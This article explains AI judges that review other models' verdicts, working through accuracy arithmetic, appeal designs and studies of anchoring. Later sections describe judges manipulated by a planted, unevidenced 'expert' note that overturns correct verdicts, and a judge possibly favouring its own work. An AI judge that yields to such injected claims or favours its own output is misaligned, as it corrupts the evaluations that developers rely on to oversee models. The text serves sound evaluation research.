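# AI judges that review other AI verdicts: when an appeal corrects errors and when it does not

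## How one AI model comes to review another's verdict

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mark answers as well as write them. Researchers call a model a *judge* when it scores an answer, chooses between answers or declares an answer right or wrong, and they call the result its *verdict*. Developers use verdicts to compare models, select training data and reward models during training. Judges make mistakes, so some developers add a second model that examines the first verdict and may overturn it, roughly as a court of appeal does. Appeal courts usually have more senior judges, but the second model is often no more reliable than the first, and in that case it is unclear what its verdict adds.

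One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, is how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer key gives 200. A model replied that she could classify three stars a minute, or 180 an hour. An AI judge receives the question, the key and the reply, along with a grading instruction published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), and must grade the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A numeric reply has to be "correct to the last significant figure" in the key, so the grade depends on how many digits of 200 are significant. The reply is correct if only the first digit is significant, because 180 rounds to 200, but incorrect if all three are.

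Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had this judge grade each reply ten times, with the randomness of its output raised, and then looked at the replies on which its grades disagreed most. Approximate numbers like the 180 were one recurring pattern. The researchers replaced the rule about significant figures with an explicit range for the judge to use. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts as correct. A second judge given the old instruction would have met the same ambiguity.

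### Where AI judges came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using AI models to grade answers, which others had already begun to try. It compared chat assistants on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. The AI judges compared two answers, scored a single answer, or graded an answer against a reference solution, as in the Cannon case. On pairs where both judges picked a winner, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts (mostly graduate students) 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. When ties were included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

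AI judges were attractive because they save human labor. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 hours of human work to label some 5,000 comments that five models had written on pupils' faulty Python programs. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written medical summaries in Google's search results, GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 separate criteria. People working at the pace of Jain's annotators would have needed more than 1,600 hours for this, and medical criteria may well take longer to check than comments on school programs.

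*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different worry, that some outputs may be too complicated for a person to judge, however much time the person has. Its example is the board game Go. When the program AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player of about its own strength can tell whether the move is good, but a novice can still count the score at the end of a game. Irving and colleagues hoped that two models arguing against each other could similarly reduce a hard question to one that a weaker judge can settle.

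### Five ways of adding a further verdict

In review, the simplest arrangement, a *reviewer* reads the question, the answer and an earlier judge's verdict, often with the reasons for it, and either keeps that verdict or replaces it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) calls the reviewer a "meta-judge" and describes pipelines in which it scores verdicts and the pipeline discards those below a threshold. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), for example, one model lists the faults in a mathematical proof, and a check of that list, called meta-verification, removes many of the faults that the first model invented.

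In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the reviewer also receives an expert's annotations of the proof. Its instructions forbid it to grade the proof afresh, so it only has to compare the verdict with the expert's findings. Most reviewers have no such annotations and must judge from the case itself, which is harder.

An *adjudicator* is a model that developers use only when earlier judges disagree. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that includes one. They had AI agents write programs for finite element analysis, the standard way of computing how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run and test their code before submitting it, but 249 finished submissions still failed the independent tests. Hamdi and colleagues wanted to know why the agents' own checks had missed the errors.

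Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, judged every failed submission separately. Each received the task, the record of the agent's work, the submitted code, a correct reference program and the test results. Each then assigned one or more labels from a fixed list of verification failures, such as tests that covered too few situations. It also gave a short reason for each label and flagged any uncertainty. In 104 cases all three models assigned the same labels, and the pipeline kept them. The other 145 cases, 58% of the total, went to GPT-6 Astra.

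GPT-6 Astra received the full original package and the three judges' labels, reasons and uncertainty flags, with the judges' names removed. It was instructed to reassess the evidence without counting votes or deferring to any one judge. It could keep labels, remove them or add new ones, and its decision was final.

According to the published counts, the three first judges assigned an average of about 437 labels each to the 249 cases, across six kinds of failure. The final classification has 484, with increases in all six kinds. The unanimous cases were left unchanged, so the whole increase comes from the disputed ones, at about one extra label for every three disputed cases. The adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, may have caught failures that the others overlooked, or it may have assigned labels more readily. Hamdi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels that could settle this, and they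 acknowledge that judges and adjudicator may both misclassify cases. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of fifteen models at writing tests that tell correct code from faulty code, but none of the three judges it overruled was among the fifteen. No model rechecked the 104 unanimous cases, where all three judges could have made the same mistake.

Voting combines several verdicts into one without an adjudicator or a fresh look at the case. The rule can be a simple majority, or it can give some judges more weight than others. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) is an early proposal to replace a single judge with a panel of different models. A developer can also hand the panel's verdicts to another model, which either picks the best one or, as Silva and colleagues describe, writes a new verdict that draws on all of them. A model that merges verdicts this way can introduce errors of its own.

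In *debate*, two models defend opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The term is also used for other designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies, gathered up to July 2025, that describe 151 systems in which models discuss a task over several rounds. The debaters settle the outcome collectively in 52.3% of these systems, most often by majority vote, and a single designated judge decides in 39.1%. More than half of the systems are therefore closer to a panel that talks before it votes, and evidence about one design does not necessarily apply to the other.

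In the remaining arrangement, *escalation*, the first verdict stands unless there is enough doubt to send the case to a stronger judge, a person or a test. Motger and colleagues found a related arrangement in 4.0% of their systems, which call a judge only after a tie or when the debaters fail to agree within a set number of rounds. The finite-element pipeline also escalated cases, but only when its judges disagreed over labels, so a case on which all three agreed went no further even if one of them had flagged it as uncertain.

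### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

To find out whether review helps, an evaluator needs *known answers*, which are labels from a source more trustworthy than the judges, such as experts, program tests or an answer key. *Accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match these labels, combines two abilities that are better measured separately. The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. How much each rate counts towards accuracy depends on the *base rate*, the share of answers that are right.

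Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of comments on pupils' programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Given 100 answers, a similar judge would produce roughly the following verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88 | 4 | 92 |
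| Wrong answers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge in the table gets 90 of the 100 verdicts right, but a judge that accepted every answer would get 92 right. Ranking judges by accuracy can put them in the wrong order for someone who cares about catching errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate in the study, 53.5%, and the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. On these 100 answers, it would catch twice as many wrong ones as the judge in the table, but its accuracy would be about 81%.

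The base rate also distorts the figure that developers usually publish, the share of answers that a judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. If θ is the true share of right answers, then on average

share accepted = θ × (true positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (1 − true negative rate).

The judge in the table accepts 94% of the answers, close to the 92% that are actually correct. When the same judge grades a weaker model that is right only half the time, it accepts about 85% of the answers, and its own accuracy drops to about 60%. Lee and colleagues work through an example with a better judge, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. It overestimates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underestimates it above that point. At exactly 75% the errors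 cancel, because out of 100 answers the judge wrongly rejects 7.5 and wrongly accepts 7.5.

In six of the ten mistakes in the table, the judge accepted a wrong answer. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar split for the three best small models it tested as judges, which made roughly 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. A reviewer that looked only at rejections could correct at most four of the ten mistakes in the table, and one that shared the first judge's tendency to accept wrong answers would leave most of the other six uncorrected.

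### Agreement, repeatability and truth

Known answers are hard to obtain, so studies often report a judge's agreement with other judges, human or artificial, instead. *MeditronFO* (2026) tests how well Google's Gemma-4-31B judges whether medical replies meet given criteria. It averages performance on "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common label. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a sample of the same data. By this measure, the two models agree with physicians about equally well. But when Gemma-4-31B graded one of OpenAI's models on such criteria, the score was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On a different set of criteria, specific to each conversation, Gemma-4-31B was more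 lenient than GPT-4.1.

The other common substitute for measuring accuracy is repeatability, or whether a judge returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a strong judge reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. Some of those verdicts must be wrong, since opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. But a repeatable judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that accepts every answer is perfectly repeatable and agrees perfectly with a copy of itself, yet its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

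The three judges in the finite-element study agreed well, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.551 and 0.880 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But Hamdi and colleagues had also used this statistic to decide when to stop refining the label definitions, so part of the agreement reflects clearer wording. Clearer wording is useful, as the Cannon case showed, but it doesn't establish that the labels are correct. Independent tests established that all 249 programs were faulty, while the explanations of why the agents missed the faults rest only on the models' verdicts.

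Some of the programs failed even though they agreed with their agents' own tests. In 71 of the 249 cases, according to the final labels, an agent's tests shared an unchecked assumption or an error with the code. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate its tests' expected results, so the code and tests agreed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

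## When a second verdict improves on the first

A reviewer raises accuracy when it turns wrong verdicts into right ones, and lowers it when it does the reverse. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong first verdicts that the reviewer puts right. The *wrongful reversal rate*, b, is the share of right first verdicts that it spoils. If the first judge is right on a share p of the cases, accuracy after review is

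A = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c.

The first term counts the right verdicts that survive review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects. Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)c − pb, which is positive only if

c/b > p/(1 − p).

Suppose a first judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and a reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls to 78%, even though the reviewer is three times as likely to fix a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. To improve on this first judge, a reviewer must correct wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. That threshold rises to nine times for a first judge that is right 90% of the time, and to nineteen times for one that is right 95% of the time.

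Both rates depend on the reviewer and on which cases the first judge got wrong, so a reviewer that improves one judge's verdicts may worsen another's.

### Two judges of equal accuracy

The simplest reviewer is a blind one, which sees the case but not the first verdict. Its verdict always replaces the first. Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those, so replacing the first verdict with the second corrects 16 errors and introduces 16 new ones.

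When two equally accurate judges choose between two labels and disagree, each is right half the time, even if their errors are correlated. Both have the same number of right verdicts, so subtracting the cases that both get right leaves each with the same number that it alone gets right. Correlated errors only make disagreements rarer. With three or more possible labels, both judges can be wrong when they disagree, so each is right less than half the time, but still as often as the other.

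Levmore, in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, makes a similar point about courts: when two judges are divided, the one who breaks the tie is no more likely to be right than the first was. Levmore proposes that a single appellate judge review the lower court, and that a second join only if the first wants to reverse. This adds a vote instead of giving the last judge the final word.

A more accurate blind reviewer helps. If the second judge is right 85% of the time and the first 80%, with independent errors, the second is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements. Accuracy rises to 85%, but that is the second judge's own accuracy, so the developer could have skipped the first verdict.

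A second verdict from an equally good judge is still informative if the developer keeps both verdicts. The two 80% judges in the example agree on 68 questions and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. The developer can therefore place more trust in the verdicts they agree on and look for other evidence where they disagree. Agreement is less informative the more the judges' errors overlap, and the overlap can be nearly complete even when the later judges are stronger. On one sample of 83 confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three stronger models repeated the wrong answer 82 times.

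### A blind review of 441 messages

The formula applies directly to data from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). The messaging company Infobip has a system that checks its customers' campaigns for compliance. People labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small classifier, Llama-3-8B, matched the human label on 219 of them (49.7%). GPT-4.1 then classified the same samples without seeing Llama's labels.

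GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52 of the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, a wrongful reversal rate of 23.7%. It was right on 48 of the 222 that the classifier had got wrong, a correction rate of 21.6%. The ratio of the correction rate to the wrongful reversal rate, c/b, is 0.91. Given the first classifier's accuracy, the ratio had to be above 0.99 for the second verdict to improve on the first. Replacing the first labels with GPT-4.1's would have reduced the number of right labels from 219 to 215, or 48.8%.

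GPT-4.1 is far larger than the classifier, but it was no more accurate on this task, and it made many of the same errors. On the 222 samples that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 146 times without having seen the classifier's answer. A reviewer with the same accuracy but independent errors would have corrected about 108 samples and spoiled about 112, making many more reversals with the same net loss of four.

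Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two additional instructions. They told GPT-4.1 to analyse the case step by step before deciding, and to disregard earlier scores and revision notes, although the blind version contained none.

| Instruction to the blind reviewer | Right labels spoiled (of 219) | Wrong labels corrected (of 222) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52 | 48 | 48.8% |
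| Analyse step by step | 70 | 82 | 52.4% |
| Disregard earlier scores | 56 | 66 | 51.9% |

With either addition, review would have raised accuracy. The step-by-step instruction made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often, and the extra corrections outnumbered the extra mistakes. But all three net changes are small, and the data are compatible with a reviewer that makes no net difference to accuracy under any of the instructions. If each changed label were equally likely to be a correction or a mistake, the two totals would commonly differ by about ten, roughly as much as they do here. Seeing the classifier's label did affect the review: with the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 corrected only about half as many errors when it saw the wrong label as when it didn't.

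### Repeated review

A developer might hope that further rounds of review would improve on a disappointing first one. Suppose that every round has the same b and c. Accuracy then stops changing once the right verdicts spoiled in a round equal the wrong ones corrected, that is, when Ab = (1 − A)c. Solving for A gives

A = c/(b + c).

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and this limit by 1 − b − c. With the rates from the plain instruction, accuracy would fall from 49.7% to 48.8%, then to 48.3% and 48.0%, and settle at about 47.7%.

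The limit doesn't depend on the first judge's accuracy. If the same rates applied to a first judge that was right 80% of the time, one review would lower accuracy to 65%, and further reviews would bring it toward the same 47.7%. A single review improves accuracy if the first judge's accuracy is below the limit, c/(b + c), and reduces it if the first judge's accuracy is above the limit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same equation for models that revise their own answers. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, on eight sets of questions. When they artificially changed the accuracy of the first answers, the final accuracy stayed the same.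 In another test, an infallible checker protected every right answer from revision, so b was zero and accuracy climbed towards 100%. The algebra is the same as for verdicts, although these models are now old and were revising answers.

The derivation assumes that the reviewer sees only the latest answer and that b and c stay the same from round to round. The second assumption is hard to meet, because the errors left after one review may be the ones this reviewer is worst at recognising. In that case c falls with each round. Yang and colleagues checked that their rates stayed roughly constant, but they also drew each new answer with some randomness, which gave the model another chance to change its answer.

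Rerunning an identical blind judge breaks the assumption. The judge receives the same input each time, so it tends to return the same verdict whether the current one is right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had twelve models judge the same 534 examples five times with the randomness setting at zero. The runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time for every combination of model and prompt. A second blind pass of GPT-4.1 over the Infobip samples would probably reproduce almost all of its labels and leave accuracy near 48.8%. After the first replacement, b and c would both drop almost to zero. The limit of 47.7% would apply only to a series of reviewers that each spoiled and corrected verdicts at the original rates.

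### Models that review their own verdicts

Biskupski and Kleber also tested informed review, in which the reviewer sees the first verdict. Their examples covered eight tasks, such as detecting harmful advice, leaked personal information or successful attempts to bypass a model's safety training. One person labelled all the examples. Six models first judged each example under three prompts. Each model then received the original task and its own verdict and explanation, with instructions to look for errors and replace the verdict if it disagreed.

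Nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse or barely changed. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 on average in F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses cases it should flag or flags cases it shouldn't. One of the few improvements was minimal and came from Gemini 1.5 Flash when its first prompt gave detailed criteria. Biskupski and Kleber connect their result with earlier work on self-correction, in which models often made their answers worse when asked to review them without outside feedback.

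A second possible explanation is that the first judge left few errors to correct. GPT-4o's best F1-score before review was 0.96, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 96% because the examples were roughly balanced between the two labels. To break even at that accuracy, a reviewer must correct wrong verdicts at 24 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. A competent reviewer could miss that target, and one that tends to make the same mistakes as the first judge has little chance of reaching it.

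All six models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how well a model from late 2026 would review its own verdicts. A newer model may have a better ratio of corrections to wrongful reversals, but if it is also a better first judge, it will need a higher ratio to gain from a review.

### Discarding verdicts instead of overturning them

In a more successful experiment, the reviewers filtered verdicts instead of replacing them. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, took 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in 61.7% of the pairs. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, then scored each of its judgments from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as accuracy, logical soundness and clarity of explanation. The pipeline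 kept only judgments with a weighted score above 4.5.

Li and colleagues describe three scoring agents, but their published results come from the two models that had scored best individually, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under their majority rule, a judgment was kept only if two scorers agreed. Of the kept judgments, 77.3% were right, compared with 68.9% when GPT-4o-mini alone scored its own judgments against a one-sentence standard. The overall figures weight the four subjects (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding) by their share of the original 350 pairs, so the gain doesn't come from keeping more judgments from the easier subjects. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the best scorers were chosen using the same judgments that produced the final figures.

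A reviewer can raise accuracy much more easily by discarding verdicts than by overturning them. If it discards a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones, the remaining set is more accurate than the original, however good the first judge was. Overturning the same verdicts on a two-way choice would raise accuracy only if the ratio of the wrong share to the right share exceeded p/(1 − p), where p is the first judge's accuracy. The conditions differ because overturning a right verdict creates an error, while discarding it only removes it from the set.

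The number of judgments kept makes a large difference here. Li and colleagues don't report it, but their percentages narrow it down. On the 154 knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 96 times, and 79.07% of the surviving judgments were right. The only whole numbers that fit are 34 right out of 43 kept and 68 right out of 86 kept. The table shows both possibilities and what would have happened if the pipeline had switched each discarded choice to the other answer (ignoring any ties).

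| Knowledge questions | If 86 survived | If 43 survived |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (right / wrong) | 68 / 18 | 34 / 9 |
| Discarded (right / wrong) | 28 / 40 | 62 / 49 |
| Accuracy of kept judgments | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy on all 154 after switching the discarded choices | 70.1% | 53.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's original accuracy on these questions was 62.3%, so the published result doesn't show whether letting the reviewer overturn verdicts would have improved accuracy or seriously reduced it. In either case, the pipeline discarded at least 68 of the 154 judgments, including at least 28 that were right.

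Li and colleagues also asked single reviewers to call each judgment correct or wrong. Of the judgments the reviewers approved, between 61.6% and 63.4% were right, hardly better than the 61.7% before review. Gains were larger with detailed scores and a high cut-off, which let a reviewer express doubt without calling the judgment wrong. Gains were also larger with better reviewers. When Llama 3.1 8B was the first judge, its choices were right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Keeping only the choices that Llama itself scored highly raised this to 51.8%, but using the stronger GPT-4o to select them raised it to 67.8%.

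A developer who is collecting training examples can discard half of them, but one who must grade every answer can't. An average calculated only from the verdicts that were kept may reflect the easier cases. Silva and colleagues count Li and colleagues' gains among the encouraging results for meta-judging, but they list biases shared between models as one of its unsolved problems.

### Which verdicts go to review

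In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) writes that losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake. When they have the right to appeal, the higher court therefore hears mainly the cases that went wrong, instead of rehearing every case. Shavell argues that this can reduce errors more cheaply than improving every trial.

Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, assume that litigants know whether an error occurred and that the appeal court is more accurate than the trial court. In the ideal case, nobody appeals a correct verdict, so the appeal court never gets the chance to wrongly reverse one. They add that a first judge who cares mainly about the final outcome may be less careful if an appeal court can correct mistakes, while one who fears being reversed may be more careful.

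Selection changes the break-even condition. If a share w of the wrong verdicts and a share r of the right ones go to review, review raises accuracy when

c/b > (p/(1 − p)) × (r/w),

where b and c are now the rates on the cases under review. Consider 1,000 verdicts of which 800 are right, and a reviewer that corrects 60% of wrong verdicts and spoils 20% of right ones. If it reviews everything, it corrects 120 and spoils 160, for a net loss of 40. If the losing side appeals 40% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones, the reviewer sees 80 of each. It then corrects 48 and spoils 16, for a net gain of 32. The reviewer is no better than before and handles less than a fifth of the cases, but half of those cases now contain an error.

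The advantage disappears if the losing side always appeals, since r and w are then both 1 and the original condition returns. Shavell explains when this happens in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). Litigants expect to gain more from an appeal when the court made an error than when it didn't. If the cost of appealing lies between those two expected gains, only the victims of errors appeal. If the cost is below both, every loser appeals, but a fee can again limit appeals to the victims of errors. Edward Schwartz's comment had questioned Shavell's assumption that appeal judges draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. Shavell's original article had already warned that if a court inferred error from the appeal itself and reversed every appealed verdict, losers with no real grievance would start appealing too.

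An AI model that contests every low grade without penalty would be like the litigant who always appeals. In many AI pipelines, some errors also have no losing side to appeal them. When a judge marks a single answer, the model that wrote it might contest a wrongful rejection but gains nothing by contesting a wrongful acceptance. Most errors by a lenient judge, like the one that accepted 94 of 100 answers in the earlier example, are wrongful acceptances, and appeals by the model that wrote the answers would not correct them.

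A developer can also choose which cases to review by the verdict itself. That same judge rejected six answers, and four of those rejections were mistakes. A reviewer that sees only the rejections improves accuracy if it corrects wrong ones at more than half the rate at which it spoils right ones. The judge's 94 acceptances included only six mistakes, so a reviewer of the acceptances would have to correct wrong ones at nearly fifteen times the rate at which it spoils right ones. In a more extreme case, from the Infobip data, the classifier's 219 right labels were 119 "drifting" and 100 "prohibited". Any "compliant" label was therefore an error, and a reviewer that looked only at those labels could not have spoiled a right one. But a developer needs known answers for at least part of the data to find such a pattern.

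Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, also adds the cost of review to the model. In the article's example, an appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society, so a direct appeal is worthwhile only when the chance of reversal is above 40%. A $20,000 preliminary screening can make weaker cases worth considering. If it sorts cases into those with a 10% chance of reversal and those with a 90% chance, and the court hears only the second group, screening is worthwhile when the initial chance is above about 23%. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and Shavell suggests that such screening could avoid much of the expense.

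A developer with a cheap screening model and an expensive review model could use the same calculation, but it counts every reversal as a benefit. That is reasonable for a court that is more accurate than the one below it. When the reviewer is only as accurate as the first judge, a high reversal rate may just mean the two often disagree.

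## What the reviewer is shown of the first verdict

The developer must choose between blind review, which hides the first verdict from the reviewer, and informed review, which shows it. In informed review, the developer must also decide how much of the first judge's reasoning to show.

The first verdict is useful evidence. Suppose a first judge that is right 80% of the time accepts an answer, and the reviewer's own reading leaves it 70% sure that the answer is wrong. If their errors are independent, the reviewer should keep the acceptance, because the first judge is more likely to be right in this case. The reviewer should overturn the verdict only if its own reading leaves it more than 80% sure that the answer is wrong.

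A reviewer that follows this rule can improve on a first judge that is just as accurate. For example, a reviewer might be right on 95% of the cases where it is confident and 65% of the others, which is 80% overall if the two groups are the same size. If the first judge is right 80% of the time in both groups, the reviewer raises accuracy to 87.5% by deciding the confident cases itself and keeping the first verdict on the others. Replacing every verdict would leave accuracy at 80%.

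But a reviewer that sees the first verdict may also defer to it for no good reason. Suppose it gives up a fixed share s of the reversals it would have made blind, regardless of whether they were justified. Its correction rate and its wrongful reversal rate then both shrink by the factor 1 − s, and so does the effect of the review:

change in accuracy = (1 − s) × [(1 − p)c − pb].

This kind of deference brings gains and losses closer to zero, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. For that, the reviewer has to defer selectively, giving up a larger share of its mistaken reversals than of its justified ones. Deference also makes agreement between the two judges less informative, because the reviewer may only be repeating the first verdict.

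### Prior scores chosen at random

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier score unrelated to the quality of the text affects judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

Each judge scored texts under three conditions: with no background information, with a statement that the text was a revision, or with that statement plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior scores at random between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings. That makes 192,000 attempts, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the condition with a prior score to the one with no background information.

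| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, by more than the variation between texts would explain. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose change is indistinguishable from zero. Model size doesn't predict the effect, since the smallest Llama model's scores changed much more than the largest's. The type of task mattered more. Scores fell by only about 0.05 points on code review but by about 0.3 on each of the other three types. The averages come from only 20 texts, so they may not carry over to other material, however many times each judge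 scored them.

The judges didn't know that the prior scores were random, and a low score from a competent judge would be a reason for doubt. But a judge that treated the score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. GPT-4.1 didn't do so on one piece of creative writing. Without background information, it gave the text a 5 almost every time. When it was shown a prior score, almost all its scores began with a 4, and the size of the prior score made practically no difference. This pattern isn't general, however, because on one summary its score rose by about 0.27 for each point in the prior score.

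Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised the judges' scores. It also can't show whether the judges reacted to the number or to learning that an earlier attempt had failed.

### Wrong labels in the compliance data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used the Infobip messages to count the errors that a visible verdict caused. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the small classifier's 222 errors when it did not see the classifier's label, but only 11.3% (25 errors) when it saw the wrong label with an attempt number and a note that this was a revision. The revision note alone made no real difference.

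For the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had been right on 167 of these when it saw no earlier verdict. It switched to the wrong label it was shown in 17 of those 167 cases (10.2%).

| Instruction | Classifier's errors corrected: label hidden / shown | Accuracy on the other 219: label hidden / wrong label shown | Right verdicts changed to the label shown |
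|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.6% / 11.3% | 76.3% / 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Analyse step by step | 36.9% / 22.5% | 68.0% / 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 29.7% / 22.5% | 74.4% / 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step analysis didn't clearly protect GPT-4.1 from the wrong labels. The warning worked better. With it, GPT-4.1 had no net loss of accuracy on the 219 samples, but it still corrected fewer of the classifier's errors when it saw the label. On the scoring task, the researchers tried both instructions on a single summary, and neither helped. The prior score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the plain instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis.

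These figures show only the harm from informed review, because GPT-4.1 was shown only wrong labels. In a real pipeline, it would also have been shown the classifier's correct labels on the 219 samples, and would probably have changed fewer of them to wrong ones. If correct labels had reduced reversals as much as wrong ones did, GPT-4.1 would have corrected 25 labels and made about 27 wrong, nearly the same net result as blind review.

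### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with tools can check the facts itself, which might make it less dependent on an earlier opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could read the agent's full record, run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task. The known answers came from program tests and similar checks.

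Each judge first assessed a case three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the case three more times with an added note that contradicted that verdict without giving evidence. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that some requirements were unmet (if the judge had passed it) or that all requirements were met (if the judge had failed it).

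The table adds up the published counts for about 980 cases per judge. The second-to-last column shows accuracy if the note appears only in cases where the judge was right, as an attacker might arrange. The last column shows accuracy if the note appears in every case.

| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Note against right verdicts only | Note against every verdict |
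|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6 was least affected by the note, but it had produced the work under review in two of the five datasets, including the largest, and may have favoured its own work. The note's effect also varied widely between datasets. It overturned 3% of Sonnet's right verdicts on software repairs and 77% of Qwen's on database tasks, although the Qwen figure is based on only 47 cases.

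The note in the last column always contradicted the judge, although Brown and colleagues describe that column as the case of a stale or mistaken earlier verdict that may point either way. The note was therefore right only where the judge was wrong, about 24–30% of the time, which is less often than most first judges would be right.

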